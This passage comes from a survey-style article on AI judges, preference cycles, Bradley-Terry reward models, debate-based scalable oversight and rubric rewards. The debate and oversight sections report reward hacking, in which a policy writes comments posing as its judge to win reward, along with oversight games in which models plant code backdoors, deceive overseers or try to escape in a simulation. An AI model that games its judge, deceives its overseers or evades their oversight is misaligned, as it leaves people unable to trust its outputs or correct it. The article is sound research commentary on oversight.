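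Both judges were less transitive when they reasoned first, as Xu and colleagues also found with GPT-4-Turbo. Some of these differences could be chance. GPT-4o's gap of 0.4 percentage points is only about 13 of the 3,200 triples (20 for each of 160 prompts). Llama's gap of 1.7 points with averaged probabilities is less likely to be chance. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning makes a judge's probabilities more extreme, because the judge commits to one line of argument. An almost even comparison can then become a firm preference in the wrong direction.

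Although reasoning made both judges less transitive, it also made them more accurate when they compared pairs on MT-Bench. With averaged probabilities, GPT-4o's agreement with unanimous human judgements rose from 85.9% to 87.3%, and Llama's from 76.5% to 80.0%. A developer can guarantee transitivity by having a judge score each response separately and comparing the average scores. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to between 83% and 84%, but Llama's did not fall.

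*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) also found no simple link between transitivity and accuracy, this time on longer answers. It collected human preferences between answers to questions that need detailed explanations, then had three language models judge a sample. Each model judged every pair three times, and the paper used the majority verdict.

| Judge | Transitivity violations | Agreement with human preferences | Change in agreement when answers swap places |
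|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% | +0.5 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% | −1.7 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% | −2.0 points |

The three judges' violation rates differed by a factor of three, while their agreement with people differed by about one percentage point. GPT-4o is the oldest of the three, so newer judges are not automatically more consistent, although the other two are cheaper than their makers' best models.

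The number of triples determines how much of the difference could be noise. With 300 triples per judge, for example, chance could explain the gap between Llama and Gemini but not GPT-4o's lead. Repeating each question three times removes only the variation between repeated answers, so a preference for one position would remain. Jahan and colleagues illustrate a cycle with the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A. If judges saw the answers within each pair in that order, one that always chose the first answer would produce a cycle every time. The two judges with the most violations also changed their choices most when the answers were swapped, so order effects may be part of the cause.

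Consistency within one set of comparisons does not guarantee the same ranking next time. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied models that compare people in pairs to decide who should get housing help or emergency care first. To measure consistency within a run, they used a coefficient based on the number of cyclic triples, $T$:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}},$$

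where $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. A judge with no cycles scores 1, and one that tosses a coin for each pair scores close to 0 when there are many people to rank. They measured stability by how closely the final rankings agreed from one run to the next.

Among versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, Llama always had the fewest cycles, but Qwen gave the most stable rankings. Pokharel and colleagues use two extreme cases to explain why these measures can disagree. A judge that ranks at random in each run never produces a cycle, but its rankings are unrelated from run to run. Another judge could report the same cycles every time and still produce a fixed ranking. Developers who count cycles in a single run would prefer the random judge. Over many runs, the Bradley-Terry model fits that judge well by giving every item the same score, but it cannot fit the other judge's repeated cycles.

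In simulations based on the Bradley-Terry model, $\zeta$ rose as the number of people grew, but in the real data it levelled off. This difference alone does not show that the model is misspecified for the real judgements, because even when the model is correct, adding people from the same population does not change the chance that a random triple forms a cycle.

### Several orderings in one model

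In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the idea that a model's inconsistencies are noise around a single ranking. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine experiment), which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

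Their test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by how often each won. For every triple $(i,j,k)$ in that order, they calculated how far the rate for $i$ over $k$ fell short of the larger of the other two rates, then took the average:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T} \max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\big),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the rate at which the model prefers $i$ to $j$ and $T$ is the set of triples. They compared $D$ with simulated data in which a single ranking and random noise produced every choice. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than noise could explain. It remained significant when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so neither could be the whole cause. A significant shortfall can still be small, though, because a test with this many comparisons can detect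 slight departures.

The result contradicts the findings of Mazeika and colleagues less directly than it may seem to, because a model's preferences can have a clear overall order and still not fit Bradley-Terry. Strong stochastic transitivity holds when every item has the same amount of noise, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but it can fail when the noise varies, as in the earlier example with rates of 60%, 84% and 69%.

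Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several rankings and draws on one of them at random for each choice. In their formula,

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right],$$

ranking $k$ has weight $\pi_k$ and gives item $i$ the score $\theta_{ik}$, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a random guess. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which counts those with small weights as less than one. Two equal rankings count as 2, and a 90/10 split as about 1.4. Asterisks mark estimates that the fitting procedure had trouble settling on.

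| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Larger models do not consistently have fewer rankings. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking on three of the four tasks, but so does the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. The newer model is more coherent on moral dilemmas but less coherent on jokes.

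Chawla and colleagues checked for overfitting by testing predictions for pairs left out of the fit. Fits with several rankings usually predicted these pairs at least as well as fits with one, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The exact number of rankings is less certain, because the method allowed at most five and, in simulations, reliably recovered four but not five. They also acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related items together.

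If the explanation is right, labels from a single AI judge can form majority cycles, just as labels from rival groups of raters can. Each of the judge's rankings is consistent, but labels drawn from several of them can form a cycle. Replacing people with one model would then not remove the disagreement, because the model's own rankings would conflict.

### Removing inconsistent labels

Developers can also make the data more consistent after judges have labelled it. The pipeline behind Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, corrects or down-weights inconsistent labels. ELSPR, a method for cleaning the data used to train AI judges, filters out comparisons that create cycles. Both should improve the Bradley-Terry model's fit, but the improvement can come from removing either mistakes or real disagreement.

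A simple filter could discard every triple whose labels form a cycle. In the earlier example of a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with three responses one point apart, this filter removes 13% of triples. All the discarded cycles are noise, but in the remaining data the best response beats the worst 94% of the time, up from a true rate of 88%. The ranking is still right, but the gaps between scores look larger than they are. Training on these inflated scores has much the same effect as weakening the KL penalty.

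The same filter has a different effect on the three groups of raters whose majorities form a cycle, in which each response beats the next two times in three. If a randomly chosen rater labels each pair, a third of triples are cyclic. After the filter removes them, each two-thirds majority shrinks to 56%, and the sum of the log odds around the cycle falls from 2.1 to 0.67. The filter makes the data fit the Bradley-Terry model much better without changing any rater's preferences.

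Developers could collect several new sets of labels for a sample of suspect triples and count the cycles in each direction, which would help them tell whether the cycles they are removing are real or noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, because the log odds around any loop add up to zero. Among the three groups of raters, one direction is eight times as common as the other.

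Correcting labels raises a similar problem if developers call a label inconsistent because it contradicts an existing reward model's prediction. That reward model gives each response one score, so changing labels to match its predictions makes the data look more like Bradley-Terry data, regardless of what the raters preferred.

Whether the lost disagreement matters depends on the question. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its population rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver has only one correct rank, so removing such contradictions is reasonable if the correction favours that rank. The same reasoning does not apply to moral judgements. In the human Moral Machine data, Chawla and colleagues found a main ranking, with a weight of 59%, that protects children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, protects doctors and executives at the expense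 of those groups. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the main human one. A developer who used it to correct human labels would get more consistent data by overruling a quarter of people's judgements. Some developers may want that, but they should choose it openly and not treat it as removing errors.

### Why coherence is not correctness

If AI judges became perfectly coherent, even on the best responses that policies can write, $L(s)$ would be close to zero. But the reward model would still learn any bias that the judges applied consistently, such as a bonus for confident answers. Pokharel and colleagues caution that their measures cannot detect a perfectly consistent bias.

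In the half-life task, Chawla and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B had a single ranking, while four other models had several. They interpret this to mean that models with partial knowledge make several kinds of mistakes, while models without it default to one uninformative ranking. Groups of human raters can also produce a single ranking when they all rely on one surface cue. A developer who chose judges by coherence alone could therefore pick the least knowledgeable one.

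Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges each err on 20% of comparisons, their majority errs on about 6% when their errors are independent, but on 20% when they all make the same mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models were more alike, even across different companies' models, and suggest overlapping training data as the cause. Agreement between such similar judges is weaker evidence that they are right. But the similarity could also reflect shared knowledge, so the finding does not show that the models share a bias.

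Coherent preferences can also be objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between outcomes involving different numbers of lives, and estimated from its choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A reward model trained on these choices could represent that exchange rate perfectly. Models may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

Defenders of AI judges can reply that a consistent bias is easier to measure and correct. Suppose experts find 400 pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in length, and a judge picks the longer answer 62% of the time. The bias toward longer answers is about 0.49 in log odds, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. If this bias is the same for every pair with a similar difference in length, developers can subtract it from the gap between the two answers' scores. A judge that favours length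 in some pairs but not others would need a separate correction for each kind of pair.

Jahan and colleagues carried out a rougher version of this check. When GPT-4o disagreed with people about which answer was better, it favoured the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases. Gemini did so in 248 of 432 and Llama in 232 of 431. GPT-4o was the most transitive of the three judges and also chose the longer answer at the highest rate, although the differences between judges could be due to chance. Developers can adjust for such a bias once they know about it, as AlpacaEval does with its length-controlled win rate.

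Developers can also retrain the judge. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated with language models given profiles based on US census data. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The experiment shows that training can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target, but not that the target represents what real people want.

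Both remedies require someone to know what the judge should have preferred. Length is easy to count, and experts can often tell whether two short answers are equally good. They may be unable to tell with two long proofs or two large programs, where a judge might consistently overlook the same subtle flaw. A correction estimated on easier work might not apply there. Training can also lead a policy to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts more often than it accepted the policy's early ones, as happened in the experiments on judge exploitation. Developers would therefore have to keep measuring the bias on each new policy's outputs.

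## Whether assisted judgement and checkable rewards remove the problem

Developers can also change what they ask the judge. RLHF usually asks which of two responses is better. Scalable oversight tends to ask something narrower, such as whether an answer is correct or meets a stated criterion, and gives the judge help in deciding. Preferences can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, but correctness can't, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on what it is compared with. In some subjects developers can replace the judge with an automatic check, which leaves no comparisons to fit. Either change would undercut the premise that developers will keep using the same kind of preference data.

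### How a verdict becomes a score

Let $q(y)$ be the chance that a judge who sees only response $y$ calls it correct. A developer can use $q(y)$ directly as the reward. The judge may still be wrong, but there is no preference model to misspecify, and ranking responses by a single number cannot produce a cycle.

Some developers may want to turn the verdicts into pairs so that they can keep their existing training methods. Suppose the judge assesses each response independently, and the developer keeps only the pairs in which one response passes and the other fails. The odds that $y$ is the winner are then

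$$\frac{q(y)\,\big(1-q(y')\big)}{q(y')\,\big(1-q(y)\big)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score $r(y)=\log\big[q(y)/(1-q(y))\big]$, and the fit is exact unless the developer also keeps the other pairs and picks their winners by coin toss. In that case, if A, B and C pass 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The model predicts 84% for the third rate from the first two. The ranking is still right, so this misfit does little harm.

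Judging each response independently matters because a judge who sees two together and says which is correct may let one influence the verdict on the other. If both are correct or both are wrong, the question has no answer, and the judge goes back to choosing by preference.

### What critiques, debate and decomposition change

A critique points out faults the judge might have missed, so it should mainly lower $q$ for wrong answers. If a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the formula above puts a correct answer 1.8 points ahead. If the judge accepts only 31% of wrong answers after reading critiques, the lead grows to 2.2 points.

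When raters read critiques but still say which response they prefer, the critiques can make the Bradley-Terry model fit worse. In the earlier example with four responses, the model fitted worst when half the raters could check the work. Critiques that raised that share from none to half would therefore reduce rater error but increase misspecification, and only raising it above half would reduce both.

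In one form of debate, a model proposes an answer and another attacks it. The judge's verdict still concerns one answer, so each answer has a single $q$ for a given critic. In the other form, each debater defends a different answer. The judge's choice then depends on how the two sets of arguments interact, and the log odds can contain a cyclic part, as in any other comparison.

Decomposition splits a judgement into smaller ones, such as checking a proof one step at a time. Suppose a judge catches a false step 90% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound step 2% of the time. A correct 20-step proof passes 67% of the time, and a 20-step proof with one false step passes 7% of the time. Each pass rate depends only on the proof being checked, so these rates cannot produce a cycle. But a correct 50-step proof passes only 36% of the time, so the reward favours short proofs, which is rater error.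 Many tasks are also hard to divide into steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave up on step-by-step reward models for its reasoning model R1, partly because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and it is hard to judge whether they are right.

### Whether weaker judges benefit

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), judges labelled a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect. In the baseline, called consultancy, the model defended its own answer. In debate, a critic also gave its view. The table shows how much debate improved the labels, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers so that a judge cannot do well by always giving the same verdict.

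| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the results, since the second pairing had a wider gap than the first and gained nothing from debate. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they have only five pairings. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers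 and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

Gains in label accuracy on a fixed set of answers may not last during training, because the policy adapts to its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same policy also learned to write critiques, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

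Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, even though the judge was asked about correctness. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an automatic check supplied the reward. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached by the normal judge with one critique. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when the judge is far behind the solver, although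 they added nothing measurable in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

In the same paper, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions, without a critic, and asked which was better. They had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. Instead, the policy learned to exploit this judge faster than the one that assessed single solutions, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. The test was preliminary, but it supports replacing preferences with verdicts on single solutions. It is not evidence of a fault in the Bradley-Terry model, because the judge's choices were used directly as the reward, without fitting scores to them.

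Debate has also helped people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group consulted a single AI adviser arguing for one statement, and its accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy may be a fairer measure of the benefit. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance.

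A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges improved accuracy reliably. Pooling people's answers can't create cycles here because each vote has only two options.

These experiments all measured accuracy or resistance to exploitation. None tested whether a judge's choices between A and B, B and C, and C and A were consistent. The judges in the two training and labelling studies mostly assessed single answers, and each of Carro and colleagues' human participants saw only one debate.

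### Oversight across a wider gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the success of oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. Language models played four games in which one side tries to mislead or evade an overseer. The paper measures general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons. It then estimates the chance that oversight succeeds across a 400-point gap when developers can bridge it in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one.

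| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberately planted flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap grows. Debate looks best, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. A more hopeful result is that, on the main set of debate questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading judges. However, Engels and colleagues used models from early 2025 and prompted them to deceive, so a policy trained against its judge might be better at misleading it.

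The estimates rest on Elo scores, which have the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. Each model gets one score as an overseer and another as an opponent. If one overseer is good at catching bluffs and another at catching subtle errors, their relative strength depends on the opponent, and these scores cannot fit that exactly. The study measures how often oversight succeeds, but its fitted curves therefore cannot show whether success depends on particular match-ups.

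A wider gap may also call for a different format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of debating. For one pair of advisers, this beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger judges. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreed answer than to judge a sophisticated argument. One-sided advice seems riskier. In a 2024 experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

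### How cycles can return

Debate strategies can beat one another in a cycle. Listing many facts might beat telling a simple story, which might beat quibbling over definitions, which might beat listing many facts. In a small test of three persuasive strategies, *Debate to Deceive* (2026) attributed 87% of the structure in their win rates to cycles.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycling in training by matching solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later versions of the policy. They saw no clear sign of it, but the versions were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

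Human judgements of written arguments look fairly consistent with a single ranking. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, collected 16,927 pairs of arguments from online debates and had five people judge each pair. After they set aside ties and unreliable labels, about 400 pairs remained per topic, and they had to drop about 35 of these (9%) to remove every cycle. They conclude that convincingness behaves like a strict ranking when ties are not allowed. But removing ties also removes the closest comparisons, where cycles are most likely. When they kept ties, they had to drop about 132 pairs per topic, though some of these were inconsistent ties rather than cycles of clear preferences. The arguments were also short comments by ordinary users, whereas a trained debater could tailor its case to a particular rival.

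A cycle of strategies distorts the verdict only if its effect outweighs the advantage of being right. The experiments by Elasky, Kenton and Carro suggest that being right gives some advantage, but not a large one with every judge.

Criteria bring a different difficulty, because someone has to combine them. Suppose a judge rates three responses out of ten:

| Response | Accuracy | Concision |
|---|---|---|
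| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 9 |

The judge weights the two criteria equally unless the responses' accuracy scores differ by more than three points, in which case accuracy gets 70% of the weight. B then beats A by 6.5 to 6, and C beats B by 7 to 6.5, but A beats C by 7.2 to 6.2. Each criterion ranks the responses consistently, and the cycle comes entirely from the change in weights. A developer can prevent the cycle by fixing the weights in advance and scoring each response separately.

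Good judges may still differ on the choice of weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a policy on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's in 262 of 300 pairs. Yet at most 1% of the answers it preferred met a criterion against redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the original model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the greater completeness as worth the extra length, but GPT-5.6-luna did not. Pooling the preferences of such judges would recreate the opposing groups that produce preference cycles among human raters.

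Some requests have no correct answer. People can reasonably differ over which poem is more moving, or how blunt to be with a grieving friend, so a judgement about which response is "correct" is still a preference. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder in such cases to tell sound reasoning from persuasive talk. Even in mathematics, two valid proofs may differ in clarity, and judging them only on correctness leaves them tied.

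### Rewards that skip the comparison

In mathematics and programming, software can often supply the reward by matching a final answer against a known one or by running tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends this idea to tasks with several criteria. In its simplest form, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y),$$

where $c_k$ records whether the response meets criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. An automatic check is the special case with a single criterion and a weight of 1. A language model usually judges the criteria, which makes the reward depend heavily on that model's quality, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

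A rubric with fixed weights still gives each response one number, so it shares the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that quality lies on a single scale. Developers choose this scale themselves instead of inferring it from people's choices. This avoids the problem of fitting preference data poorly, but the rubric can still misdescribe what people want, and developers won't discover this during training unless they compare the rubric with people's judgements.

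Rubric-based training can also reintroduce pairwise choices. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards judgements that match the recorded preference between two responses. The judge sees both responses at once, so its choices can form cycles even though it follows a written rubric.

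These rewards also have faults. The rubric-trained policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* covered more of the required points on research questions, and its score rose from 51.8 to 62.9, but its answers became less focused. A check on the final answer can reward a correct result reached by bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning in mathematics, and reports that a mix of automatic checks and rubrics did better than either alone. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses rubrics to train coding agents, reports that writing good ones is still largely manual work. Policies can also overfit to the problems they train on. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much larger with automatic checks than with an AI judge. A general preference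 model would not fix any of these faults, because they don't come from fitting one score to inconsistent choices.

### What is left to Bradley-Terry models

Umer and colleagues describe post-training as split into two largely separate tracks. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks handles mathematics and code, while preference-based methods such as DPO handle open-ended writing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can and leaves open-ended helpfulness to learned reward models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that these models generally assume Bradley-Terry. It also notes that rules are hard to write where many different answers are right, as with proofs, so even mathematics is not wholly checkable.

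Laboratories' reports show a similar division. DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format to train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, it did so because a policy might exploit a learned reward model during large-scale training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model from the company StepFun, describes the rewards for each task.

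| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Logic, code and instruction following | Rule-based checks |
| Science and technical subjects | A model that verifies the answer |
| Research reports | A language model applying a rubric, with three grades per criterion |
| Other open-ended tasks | A reward model that compares the response with a fixed reference response |

In the last row, StepFun trains the reward model on pairs with essentially the Bradley-Terry loss and converts its score into a Bradley-Terry win rate. Because this model takes two responses as input, it could represent a cycle. But the policy only learns how often each response beats the reference, so a cycle can still mislead it, as with any policy trained against a fixed baseline. Varying the reference would reduce this risk.

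Rubrics are replacing Bradley-Terry scores for some open-ended tasks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4's developers combine rubric-guided data with a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement. GLM-5's developers score chat and role-play on qualities such as creativity and coherence. The survey adds that laboratories often document these practices only in part, so outsiders cannot tell how much post-training still depends on Bradley-Terry scores. The reports do show that the share has shrunk in subjects where progress is easiest to measure, and that the scores are still used mainly for conversation, advice and creative writing.

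Automatic checks and rubrics also change which responses a preference model has to rank. Once they have rejected the responses with clear faults, the rest are likely to be closer in quality, so the same inconsistency in raters' choices could matter more than it did among all the responses.
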